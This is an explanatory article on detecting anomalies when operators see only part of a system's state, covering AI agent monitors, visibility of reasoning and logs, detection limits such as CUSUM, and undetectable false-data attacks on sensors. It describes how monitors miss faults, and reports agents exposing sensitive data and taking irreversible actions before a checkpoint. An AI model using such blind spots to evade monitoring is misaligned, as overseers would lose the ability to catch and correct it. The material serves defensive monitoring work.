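# Detecting anomalies in AI systems when operators see only part of the system's state

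## What an operator can and cannot see of an AI system

Anomaly detection means noticing when a system has stopped behaving normally. Engineers have long applied it to machines, computer networks and industrial plants, and they now apply it to AI systems. In each case the operator, whoever is responsible for watching the system, works from records such as sensor readings, log files or a model's text output. Those records cover only part of what happens inside the system, and the faults the operator can catch depend largely on which part that is.

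### Basic terms

A pharmacist monitors a medicine refrigerator with a single thermometer. The refrigerator's *state* is everything that determines what it does next, recorded or not, including the temperature on every shelf, the thermostat setting, the wear in the compressor, and the condition of the door seal. The thermometer is an *observation channel*, a route by which information about the state reaches an observer. The pharmacist works under *partial observability* because she receives only some function of the state, y = g(s), where s is the state and y is the reading. Many different states give the same y, so she can't tell from a reading of 4 °C whether the compressor is sound or will fail tonight.

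An *anomaly detector* is a rule or model that raises an alarm when observations differ from normal behaviour. For example, a pharmacist might set a buzzer to sound when a fridge reads above 8 °C. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, so if the buzzer sounds in 15 of 20 real faults, the TPR is 75 per cent. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, so if the buzzer sounds on 10 of 1,000 normal days, the FPR is 1 per cent. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. If the compressor fails at 2 a.m. and the reading doesn't pass 8 °C until 5 a.m., the delay is three hours. Lowering the threshold to 6 °C would catch more faults, and sooner, but the buzzer would also sound more often when someone had just left the door open.

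When the watched system is an AI, people usually call the detector a *monitor*, and it is often itself a language model. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a human.

### The layers of an agent's state

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. A typical agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The software sends text to the model, which returns text that may include a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

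In one kind of refund task, which *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses as a test case, an agent receives a refund request, reads the refund policy and two order records, and updates one of the orders. Its actions depend first on its prompt and context, which include the company's instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier steps. The model uses this text to compute activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. Someone with the exact context can recompute them almost exactly, but only if they also have the model's weights (its trained parameters). The model may then write reasoning text, also known as its chain of thought, before it answers or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to look up or change an order.

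A tool call starts programs, which can start other programs, open files or make network connections that the agent's own software may not record. Many agents also have stored memory, notes or a database that persists between sessions. Other agents can be part of the state too. In a larger version of the refund example, one agent checks the policy, another calls the payment system and a third verifies the outcome. A change in the format of the policy agent's output then makes the payment call fail. Finally, the state includes the outside world, because whatever the order database or the payment system returns goes back into the context and affects the next step.

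Wang and colleagues measured how well a monitor performs when it has access to many of these layers. They ran 32 tasks three times each and planted one bad decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Their monitor received the agent's messages, its tool calls, the tool results, any errors and snapshots of the state. It flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones, a TPR of 100 per cent and an FPR of zero. With only 24 clean runs, however, the true FPR could still be about 12 per cent, and natural faults may be less distinct than planted ones. A perfect TPR is also of limited use if detection comes after the harm. One run in eight still included an unsafe operation because the agent had done something irreversible before the monitor's next checkpoint.

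In live systems the delay can be far longer. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

### Who sees which layer

Few operators can see as much of a system as those experimenters could. In a common commercial arrangement, one company develops the model, another builds and deploys an agent on top of it, a cloud host supplies some of the computers, and a user gives the agent its task.

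The model developer sees what passes through its programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to call the model. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the developer receives each input and returns each output but cannot see the agent's tools, its execution environment or its actions in the world. The paper assumes that the developer's log ties each call to a session. Anthropic's researchers, however, had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions when they studied 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. They also could not determine whether financial trades ordered by the model took place, or whether a human reviewed an action further downstream. They could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

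The deploying company runs the agent's software, so it sees the agent's inputs and outputs by default, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out. According to Microsoft, logs of an AI system can capture user prompts, model responses, the agents and tools involved, and the data sources consulted. The company normally cannot see inside the model, however. Anthropic's documentation says that developers never receive the raw chain of thought. They receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, along with a summary or no text at all. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise describes reasoning that users see only in summarised form. Operators can see more with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run the company's open-weight models can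 return the raw reasoning, which its hosted models do not offer. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also record activations.

It is harder to establish what a cloud host can see. Google Cloud logs its staff's access to customer data in its generative AI and agent-hosting services, with some exceptions, which implies that staff can access such data. Whether a host can also read a model's hidden reasoning is less clear. The reasoning that customers receive can change with the model version. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning through Amazon's service, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy. A customer whose monitor relied on the full text would have lost access to it by upgrading.

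What users can see depends almost entirely on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten agents displayed detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six displayed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. The count of ten may overstate how much users can see, since some of the "visible" reasoning could be a summary of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI supply.

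The table assumes the deploying company calls a hosted model directly and runs the agent's software itself, on its own or rented machines. Some entries, such as those for stored memory, follow from who runs the software rather than from a published statement.

| Layer | Model developer | Deploying company | Cloud host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Yes, call by call | Yes | Within reach if stored or processed on its service | Own messages |
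| Activations | Yes, if it records them | No; yes if it runs an open-weight model instead | Unclear | No |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Usually a summary or nothing | Unclear | Depends on the product |
| Tool calls | The request, without proof that it was carried out | Yes, if its software logs them | Within reach if the agent runs there | Detailed traces in 10 of 30 products |
| Programs those calls start | No | Only with recording on the machine itself | Within reach if they run there | Only on the user's own machine |
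| Stored memory | Only what the agent copies into a prompt | Yes | Within reach if stored there | Depends on the product |
| Other agents | Separate calls, with no reliable link | Its own agents | Agents that it hosts | What the interface displays |
| Outside world | No | Replies that the tools return | No | Effects that reach the user |
| Main sources | Chocron and colleagues; Anthropic | *Visibility into AI Agents*; Anthropic; Wang and colleagues | Google Cloud | Staufer and colleagues |

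No column is complete. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from workshops and a literature review that developers, hosts and providers each hold partial information.

### Four reasons why information is missing

A gap in an operator's view can arise in four ways, and the cause matters because it determines the remedy.

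Operators often cannot see what an AI system did because nobody recorded it. ARMO, a security vendor, gives the example of a developer who adds a new tool to an agent and forgets to connect it to the tracer, the component that writes the record. The agent can then use the tool without leaving an entry. ARMO judges such oversights to be far more common than deliberate evasion. A log may also cover less than its name suggests. SenseOn, another vendor, reports that the enterprise audit log of the coding tool Cursor covers administrative and security events such as logins, role changes and the creation of access keys. Such a log does not record what an agent did during a task. Participants in NIST's workshops raised the problem of employees using AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record of the session. Recording more would address these gaps, but Rao and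 colleagues also cite a limit that logging cannot remove. Messages between distributed agents take time to travel, so nobody can capture the states of all the agents at the same instant.

Operators sometimes keep only a sample of the data, usually to save money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of network security, where engineers may log one in every 1,000 packets. If each packet is selected independently with that probability, an intrusion that uses ten packets has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, and one that uses 1,000 packets has about a 63 per cent chance. Sampling therefore preserves evidence of large, sustained anomalies but misses most brief ones. Truncation instead favours recent data. Wang and colleagues note that many agent frameworks keep only the most recent part of a long context and may discard important early instructions. An operator who saves only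 the current context also loses those instructions, which are needed to judge whether the agent's later actions were correct.

Another party may have the record but withhold it. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes how Patrick McCanna opened the session logs that Claude Code had saved to his disk and found a 600-character signature where he had expected the model's reasoning. The signature is an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and Anthropic holds the key. McCanna adds that customers can get the full text under an enterprise agreement, which seems inconsistent with the unqualified "never" in Anthropic's documentation. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that its privacy commitments to business customers may rule out sharing too. More logging does not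 solve these problems, because the operator needs either an agreement or a way to get an answer from the record without receiving the record itself.

Finally, an operator may have the record but be unable to interpret it. Wang and colleagues describe a patient who asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment, but to keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no replacement. Every tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log detector raises no alarm. The log shows the order of the calls, but only someone who knows what the patient asked for can recognise that order as a fault. Activations are even harder to interpret, since an engineer can save them in full and still have little idea what most of the numbers mean. A record can also be too large to interpret. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this problem to that of security analysts,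 who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

### AI as the detector and AI as the thing watched

In anomaly detection, AI can be either the detector or the system being watched. In the first case, a trained model might flag faults from a power station's sensors or a data centre's logs, while in the second, a monitor might read the record of a coding agent. Wang and colleagues separate the two jobs into "AIOps", the use of machine learning to run ordinary computer systems, and "AgentOps", the work of keeping agents themselves reliable and safe.

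The same limits apply to physical machines and AI agents, because a detector can respond only to the observation y, not directly to the state s. If a healthy state and a faulty one produce the same observation, the detector has to treat them alike, whether the hidden part is a worn valve or a program that a tool call started. One practical difference is that an agent's record often consists of text the agent itself wrote, including its reasoning and its reports of what it has done. A thermometer is separate from the refrigerator, and its errors have little to do with the compressor's condition. As Wang and colleagues observe, the process that generates an agent's data can itself be the source of the anomaly, so the fault an operator is looking for may also have distorted the evidence.

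## Why missing signals limit every detector

Most faults make some of an operator's observations more common and others rarer, so a single reading is evidence for or against a fault but not proof. Given the probability of each reading with and without the fault, a statistician can calculate the highest true positive rate that any detector could reach at a chosen false positive rate.

### A ceiling on detection

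Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the observations when the system is working normally, and P₁ the distribution during a particular anomaly. Suppose a refrigerator's display has only three readings: cold, normal and warm. These appear on 5, 90 and 5 per cent of checks when the refrigerator is healthy, and on 5, 60 and 35 per cent when its compressor is failing.

The *total variation distance*, TV(P₁, P₀), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to the same set of observations. Here it is 30 percentage points, the gap for "warm". It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences for all the readings, ½(0 + 30 + 30) = 30.

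This distance limits every detector:

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

The proof follows from the definition of total variation. If a detector raises an alarm on a set of observations A, its TPR is P₁(A) and its FPR is P₀(A). Total variation is the largest gap between P₁(A) and P₀(A) over all possible sets, so no detector's gap can exceed it. Randomness doesn't help, because a randomized detector's gap is an average of the gaps of deterministic detectors. In the refrigerator example, a buzzer that sounds on "warm" reaches this limit, with a TPR of 35 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent.

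Researchers have used this inequality outside engineering. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes how Sadasivan and colleagues applied it in 2023 to software that tries to tell machine-written text from human writing.

An operator usually wants the highest TPR at an FPR she can tolerate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares the likelihood ratio p₁(y)/p₀(y) with a threshold (Xie, Zou and colleagues, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021). This ratio is how much more probable the observation is under the anomaly than under normal operation. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove that a threshold of 1 gives the smallest possible sum of the two error rates, and at that setting the detector reaches the total variation ceiling.

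### Processing cannot restore lost information

Seeing only part of a system's state can limit how well even the best detector performs. The operator sees y = g(s) rather than the full state s, so any alarm rule based on y is also a rule based on s. It raises an alarm for exactly those states whose y falls in the alarm set. Someone who saw the whole state could therefore use every detector available to the operator, and might have better ones too. This means the total variation distance between the normal and anomalous distributions of y cannot exceed the distance between the corresponding distributions of s. The same argument covers a noisy sensor, as long as the anomaly doesn't change how the noise depends on the state, because the noise can be treated as part of s.

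Statisticians call this the *data-processing inequality*. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves it for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of evidence, and extends the proof to the wider family of f-divergences. That family includes total variation, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains.

The loss can be total. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the three-way display with one light that comes on only when the reading is cold. The light comes on in 5 per cent of checks whether or not the compressor is failing, so the distance falls from 30 points to zero.

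The inequality also applies to any later processing of y. A summary of a log is a function of the log, and so is the output of a larger model given that log. Some systems estimate a missing sensor's value from the remaining sensors. This may help a mediocre detector use its data better, but the estimate adds no information to y.

Detectors can fail to use information that the system recorded. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs that AI agents wrote to play games and run simulated services, together with checks that the agents wrote to catch failures. The researchers changed the environment, for example by swapping two controls, and counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance. In the arcade game Seaquest, the agents' own checks missed 52 per cent of failures. Adding checks on relevant relationships between recorded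 variables cut the misses to about 4 per cent, while adding unrelated checks left them at 50 per cent. Even 32 randomly chosen relationships cut the misses to about 4 per cent, so most of the evidence that the original checks missed was already in the record.

In AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, a more general monitor missed 61 per cent of the failures among programs that the coding agent Codex had written. Those failures involved changes to formats, identities and nested data structures, which the monitor did not record, so applying a better rule to its existing statistics would have been of little use.

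### Losing one signal out of four

This example shows how much one missing signal can weaken a detector. Suppose an operator measures four things about an agent every minute: the number of tool calls, the length of its replies, its outgoing network traffic and the free disk space. She rescales each measurement to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. Assume that the measurements follow independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and that an anomaly raises their means by 1, 1, 3 and 0 respectively without changing their spread.

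The likelihood ratio test then reduces to a weighted sum, x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. Network traffic gets three times the weight of tool calls or reply length because the anomaly moves it three times as far, and disk space gets no weight at all. In normal operation the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √11. The anomaly raises its mean to 11, which is √11, or about 3.32, standard deviations. More generally, the separation is

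d = √(1² + 1² + 3² + 0²) ≈ 3.32

For an FPR of 1 per cent, the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for normal operation. The anomaly raises the mean to 3.32 standard deviations above normal, so the detector misses only cases that fall at least 0.99 standard deviations below the anomaly's mean. Its TPR is Φ(3.32 − 2.33), or about 84 per cent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

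If nobody records network traffic, d falls to √2 (about 1.41) and the best possible TPR falls to 18 per cent. An operator who sees only disk space gets a TPR of 1 per cent, the same as she would get by raising alarms at random on 1 per cent of cases.

The table also gives the share of alarms that are real when one case in 1,000 is anomalous.

| Signals available | Separation d | Total variation | Best TPR at 1% FPR | Share of alarms that are real |
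|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.32 | 90% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Network traffic only | 3.00 | 87% | 75% | 7.0% |
| All except network traffic | 1.41 | 52% | 18% | 1.8% |
| Disk space only | 0 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |

Counting signals says little about coverage. Network traffic alone is far more useful than the other three measurements together.

The total variation ceiling can also be loose at a strict FPR. Without network traffic data, it allows a TPR of 53 per cent at 1 per cent FPR, but the best detector achieves only 18 per cent. That detector reaches the ceiling at a TPR of 76 per cent and an FPR of 24 per cent, which few operators could tolerate.

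The last column depends on the base rate, which is how common anomalies are. A million cases include 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 normal cases. An FPR of 1 per cent produces 9,990 false alarms whichever signals the operator has. With all four signals, she also gets 839 real alarms, which are 7.7 per cent of all her alarms. Without network traffic, she gets 181 real alarms, or 1.8 per cent. Her staff must then investigate an average of about 56 alarms, instead of about 13, to find one anomaly.

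An operator could set a stricter threshold, but it will miss more anomalies when a signal is missing. At a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, the detector with all four signals still catches about 51 per cent of anomalies, and roughly half of its alarms are false. Without network traffic, it catches only 3 per cent of anomalies at the same false positive rate, and about 94 per cent of its alarms are still false.

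### A signal that the anomaly does not affect

Disk space was useless in that example because it was independent of the other measurements. A signal that the anomaly doesn't affect can still be useful when it helps explain normal variation in another signal.

Suppose an operator records an agent's tool calls and the number of requests from its users. Both rise in busy periods, and their correlation is 0.9. An anomaly raises tool calls by one standard deviation but leaves user requests unchanged. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the best detector using only tool calls detects about 9 per cent of anomalies, because an ordinary busy period looks much like the anomaly. The best detector using only user requests detects 1 per cent, and the best one using both signals detects about 49 per cent.

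Detection improves because the operator can subtract the part of the tool-call count that user requests predict. In normal operation, the remainder, x₁ − 0.9x₂, has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The anomaly still moves it by 1, which is now 2.29 standard deviations instead of one. An operator who stopped monitoring user requests because no known anomaly affects them would lose most of her ability to detect this one.

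Real machines have correlations of this kind. In *Partially-Observable Sequential Change-Point Detection for Autocorrelated Data via Upper Confidence Region*, Xu, Xian and colleagues (2024) show six signals from a milling machine, including motor currents, vibration and acoustic emissions. Four of them correlate strongly and positively with one another, and negatively with the other two. Xu and colleagues point out that observed signals can carry information about an unobserved one, and that a detector loses power if it ignores the correlations. Their detector also chooses which signals to observe at each step, which can help when sensors are scarce.

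### Evidence that builds up over time

So far the detector has used only one minute of data. If an anomaly persists, the operator can combine readings from several minutes. Without network traffic, six minutes of independent readings give a separation of √12, or 3.46, slightly more than one minute of readings from all four signals. A longer observation period can therefore make up for a missing signal, provided the harm would not occur before it ends.

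The operator doesn't know when an anomaly will start, however, so she can't choose the right six minutes in advance. The CUSUM procedure, short for "cumulative sum", solves this problem. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. After each observation, the detector does the following:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio, ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)]. It is positive when the observation fits the anomaly better than normal operation, and negative when it fits worse.
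2. Add it to the running sum.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum has reached the threshold.

Without network traffic, the log-likelihood ratio in the example is x₁ + x₂ − 1. A normal minute with readings of 0.3 and −0.4 contributes −1.1, but the sum is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a sum at zero stays there. If the anomaly then begins and the next readings are 1.4 and 0.9, the sum rises to 1.3. Readings of 0.8 and 1.1 a minute later raise it to 2.2. The ratio averages −1 per minute before the anomaly and +1 afterwards. Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total, which the anomaly would have to cancel before the detector could respond.

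The average contribution during the anomaly is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from P₀ to P₁:

KL(P₁‖P₀) = the average of ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)] when y comes from P₁

For a Gaussian signal whose mean shifts by d standard deviations while its spread stays the same, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and anomalous behavior is d²/2. The divergences of independent signals add together. The four measurements contribute 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 0, so network traffic supplies 4.5 of the total of 5.5.

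Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain how this determines the delay. A threshold equal to the natural logarithm of the desired mean time between false alarms keeps false alarms at least that rare on average. After the anomaly starts, the sum climbs towards the threshold at an average rate equal to the KL divergence. This gives

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / KL(P₁‖P₀)

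Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 minutes, or roughly one a week. The threshold is then ln(10,000), about 9.2. With all four signals, the expected delay is 9.2/5.5, or about 1.7 minutes. Without network traffic, it is 9.2/1, or about 9.2 minutes. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would raise the 9.2-minute delay only to 13.8 minutes, while halving the KL divergence would double it.

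Accumulating evidence is still much better than judging each minute separately. Without network traffic data, a detector that looked only at the latest minute would take about 94 minutes on average to catch the anomaly at the same false-alarm rate.

No rule can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms must be rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, describes how in 1971 he compared the worst-case expected delays of procedures with the same minimum mean time to a false alarm. Lorden showed that CUSUM's delay comes close to the smallest possible as false alarms become rarer. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that measure.

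The delay formula is an approximation, and it is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared the corresponding theory for a related procedure with simulations in which one Gaussian signal shifted by 1. When the probability of a false alarm was 12 per cent, the predicted delay was 10.3 steps and the simulated delay was 6.9. When the probability was about six in a million, the delays were 30.2 and 27.6 steps. The estimate of 1.7 minutes is therefore best read as one or two minutes, perhaps slightly more.

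### When more data cannot help

If the operator sees only disk space, P₀ and P₁ are identical, so the KL divergence is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so evidence never accumulates, and every detector's true positive rate equals its false positive rate however long it runs. A more capable model or more of the same log wouldn't help. The operator needs a different observation channel, or a way to act on the system that makes the two conditions produce different observations. In controlled machinery, a fault can be undetectable in this way if it moves the state in a direction that the sensors don't register.

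This holds only if the distributions of whole sequences are identical, not just those of individual observations. In the appointment example above, the calls were in the wrong order, though no single call was faulty. Before concluding that a log contains no evidence, an operator should check whether the detector discards the order, timing or combinations of events.

Distributions that differ only slightly can be indistinguishable in practice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives the example of n independent observations from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of either 0 or 1/n. With 10,000 observations, the shift is 0.0001, and pooling them all gives a separation of only 0.01. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the best TPR is about 1.03 per cent. More observations would eventually reveal a fixed shift of that size, but they would come too late for an anomaly that had already ended or done its damage.

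### How far real detectors fall short

These calculations assume that the designer knows both distributions and uses the best possible detector. The simple delay formula also assumes that observations are independent over time and that the anomaly begins abruptly and persists. In practice, these assumptions rarely all hold.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied monitors that track a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and try to detect when the model starts making things up. Each monitor received 33 measurements per token. Itkin estimated the measurements' KL divergence at 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum detection delay was ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

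A CUSUM detector that assumed independent Gaussian measurements had a detection delay of 41 tokens. A recurrent neural network that learned its own running measure of evidence had a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught. But every detector caught fewer than a third of the cases at this false-alarm rate. When Itkin counted the misses, the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. He calculated that the available divergence was 4.5 times what the learned score used, and attributed much of the remaining gap to the short detection period.

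The 1.3-token minimum is doubtful because Itkin estimated the divergence with the same Gaussian assumption that he blames for the 41-token detector's poor performance. If that assumption misrepresents the measurements, the true minimum could be higher or lower. The permitted false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens is also high. A typical answer had about 120 tokens, so an entirely accurate answer would trigger more than one false alarm on average. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of accurate answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

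Designers often know P₀ much better than P₁. As Veeravalli and Banerjee point out, changes are usually rare, which leaves time to learn what normal operation looks like. One solution is to consider a family of possible anomalies and, at each step, compute the evidence for the one that fits the data best. For some standard families, once false alarms are rare enough, this gives nearly the same delay as knowing the anomaly in advance, but in general the detector must keep all past data. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) instead designs a single CUSUM test for a range of distributions. This test needs only a running sum, but it generally detects changes more slowly than a test built for the correct pair of distributions.

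For detectors of machine-written text, P₁ (the distribution of AI output) is easier to learn than P₀ (the distribution of student writing). *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* observes that a designer can query AI systems and study their output, whereas P₀ has to cover the writing of every student.

A detector that learns only P₀ can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Cao and colleagues' general monitor learned the usual ranges of recorded variables from 20 normal runs of each program. In Seaquest it missed only 5 per cent of failures and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed, but it raised an alarm in 69 per cent of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a program's count of successes fell below half its usual level, missed 7 per cent of failures and raised an alarm in only 11 per cent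 of those harmless cases. That rule needs a record of the outcome, which the AppWorld programs did not have because they could not observe whether their reports were correct.

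## Faults that measured outputs do not reveal

A fault in an unmeasured part of a machine can still show up in the operator's readings if that part affects something she measures. Control engineers use a mathematical model of how the parts influence one another to work out which faults will appear in the readings, how long they will take to appear, and how strongly they will show.

### A refrigerator with two compartments

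Suppose the pharmacist's refrigerator has a front and a rear compartment, and her only thermometer is in the front. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which the front and the rear are too warm. A linear model of the refrigerator is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + f(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The vector x(t) holds both values at step t. The matrix A describes how they change in one step, f(t) is whatever a fault adds, and C selects what the sensors measure. Here C = (1, 0), so y = x₁.

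The cooling system removes half of any excess warmth at each step. If a wall seals the compartments off from each other, the rows of A are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). A damaged door then starts adding f degrees to the rear at every step. The rear's excess warmth approaches 2f, the level at which cooling removes as much heat as the door lets in. The front stays at its normal temperature, so the thermometer never registers the fault.

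This changes if a vent in the wall lets the front gain 0.2 degrees per step for each degree of excess in the rear, which makes the first row of A (0.5, 0.2).

| Steps since the fault began | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess in the rear | f | 1.5f | 1.75f | 1.88f | 1.94f | 2f |
| Excess reading, no vent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess reading, with vent | 0 | 0.2f | 0.4f | 0.55f | 0.65f | 0.8f |

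The reading responds one step later than the rear, first by 0.2f and eventually by 0.8f. If f is 5 degrees, the rear ends up 10 degrees too warm while the thermometer reading rises by just under 4. If both compartments are normally at 4 °C, a buzzer set to sound above 8 °C would stay silent even as the rear approached 14 °C.

A detector with a model can respond sooner. It predicts what each reading would be if nothing were wrong, then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the *residual*. It raises an alarm when the residual is larger than sensor noise can explain. In this example the predicted excess is zero, so the residual is the bottom row of the table.

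The detector rarely knows the exact starting state, so Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, use *observers*, which correct their estimate of the state after each new reading. This correction can also absorb part of a fault. If an observer adds half of each residual to its estimate of the front temperature, the refrigerator's residual settles at 0.4f instead of 0.8f.

### The observability matrix

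For a system with n state variables, the *observability matrix* stacks the rows of C, CA, CA², ..., up to CAⁿ⁻¹. Each block shows how the starting state affects the readings at one step. With no noise and no fault, the operator can work out the starting state from n successive readings if the matrix has rank n, meaning its columns are independent. If the rank is lower, some differences between starting states never affect the readings.

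With the sealed wall, the observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The second column contains only zeros, so the rear temperature has no effect on any reading. With the vent, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2), and the operator can recover the rear temperature from two readings:

x₂(0) = [y(1) − 0.5y(0)] / 0.2

The rank gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how weak the evidence is. Dividing by 0.2 magnifies the sensor noise. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the estimate of the rear temperature has an error of about 5.6 degrees. A vent a hundred times smaller would leave the rank at 2 but raise the error to about 560 degrees.

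Weak coupling also delays detection. Suppose the door adds 1 degree per step, the noise is Gaussian and the detector knows what trace the fault would leave. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the CUSUM threshold is again about 9.2. The detector needs roughly 33 steps on average to reach it using the front thermometer, but would need only six or seven using a thermometer in the rear.

### Faults that look like healthy operation

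Observability describes what an operator can learn about the state when no fault is acting. Even in an observable system, a fault can affect several parts so that the effects on the reading cancel. In the refrigerator, a fault that warmed the rear could also cool the front by exactly as much as the vent warmed it. The thermometer reading would then not change, even though the observability matrix has full rank.

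Fabio Pasqualetti, Florian Dörfler and Francesco Bullo gave the general condition in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2013). An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings without it, from some possible starting state. This limits every detector, even one with a perfect model and no sensor noise, because the total variation distance between the distributions of readings in the two cases is zero.

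Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter had already examined this problem in electricity networks, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). A control centre finds the grid state that best fits the readings from many meters, then examines the residuals to check whether the readings agree with one another. In a linear model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where Hx gives the readings the meters should return for state x, and e contains the errors. If e equals Hc for some vector c, the readings fit the state x + c as well as the true readings fit x. The residuals don't change, so the check cannot distinguish the false readings from a real change in the grid.

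A junction in a power network might take in 10 megawatts (MW) and send out 4 and 6 MW along two lines, with a meter on each of the three lines. If the incoming meter reads 11 while the others are correct, the readings don't balance, and the operator knows that something is wrong. But if the incoming meter and the meter on the 6 MW line both read 1 MW too high, the readings are 11, 4 and 7. These balance, so they could also come from a healthy network carrying more power.

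### How redundant sensors help

The *security index* is the smallest number of sensors whose combined errors can be undetectable. In the junction it is two. A detector can always detect errors in fewer sensors than the index, at least when there is no noise. It may also detect errors in that many sensors or more, but only if the readings don't match a possible state.

Finding the faulty sensor is harder than noticing that one exists. When the junction's meters read 11, 4 and 6, the incoming meter may be 1 MW too high, or either outgoing meter may be 1 MW too low. The best fit spreads the discrepancy evenly, with residuals of 0.33, −0.33 and −0.33, so the residuals don't show which meter is wrong. Lee and colleagues prove that correcting errors in any q sensors requires enough redundancy to detect errors in any 2q. Installing a second meter on every line raises the junction's index from two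 to four, so the operator can detect errors in any three meters and correct an error in any one.

For a system that changes over time, the index is

α = the minimum number of non-zero entries in Cv, over all eigenvectors v of A

An eigenvector is a pattern in the state that keeps its form as the system evolves, apart from growing, shrinking or oscillating. The formula counts the sensors that respond to each pattern and takes the smallest count. If no sensor responds to some pattern, as with the rear of the sealed refrigerator, the index is zero and the system isn't observable.

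Lee and colleagues give the example of a machine with three rotating masses joined in a row by springs. Its state consists of the angle and speed of each mass. Three sensors measure the angles, and two more measure the differences between neighbouring angles. If all three masses turn by the same amount, only the three angle readings change. Every other pattern affects more sensors, so the index is three. In a simulation, the researchers corrupted the first angle sensor after two seconds, and their estimator continued to track the true state closely.

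Noise weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. Suppose the error of each healthy meter at the junction never exceeds 0.1 MW. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the detector raises an alarm when any residual exceeds √3 × 0.1, or about 0.17 MW. If only one meter is faulty, their theorem guarantees that any undetected error is no larger than about 0.82 MW. A fault can therefore go undetected at up to about eight times the size of the noise, because the best fit spreads it over all three meters.

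Identifying the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' method compares estimates from different subsets of sensors. It needs to test only five subsets when at most one of five sensors is corrupt, but about 848 million when up to ten of 40 are. Their algorithm reduces the computation by running this search only when the sensors it currently treats as uncorrupted stop agreeing.

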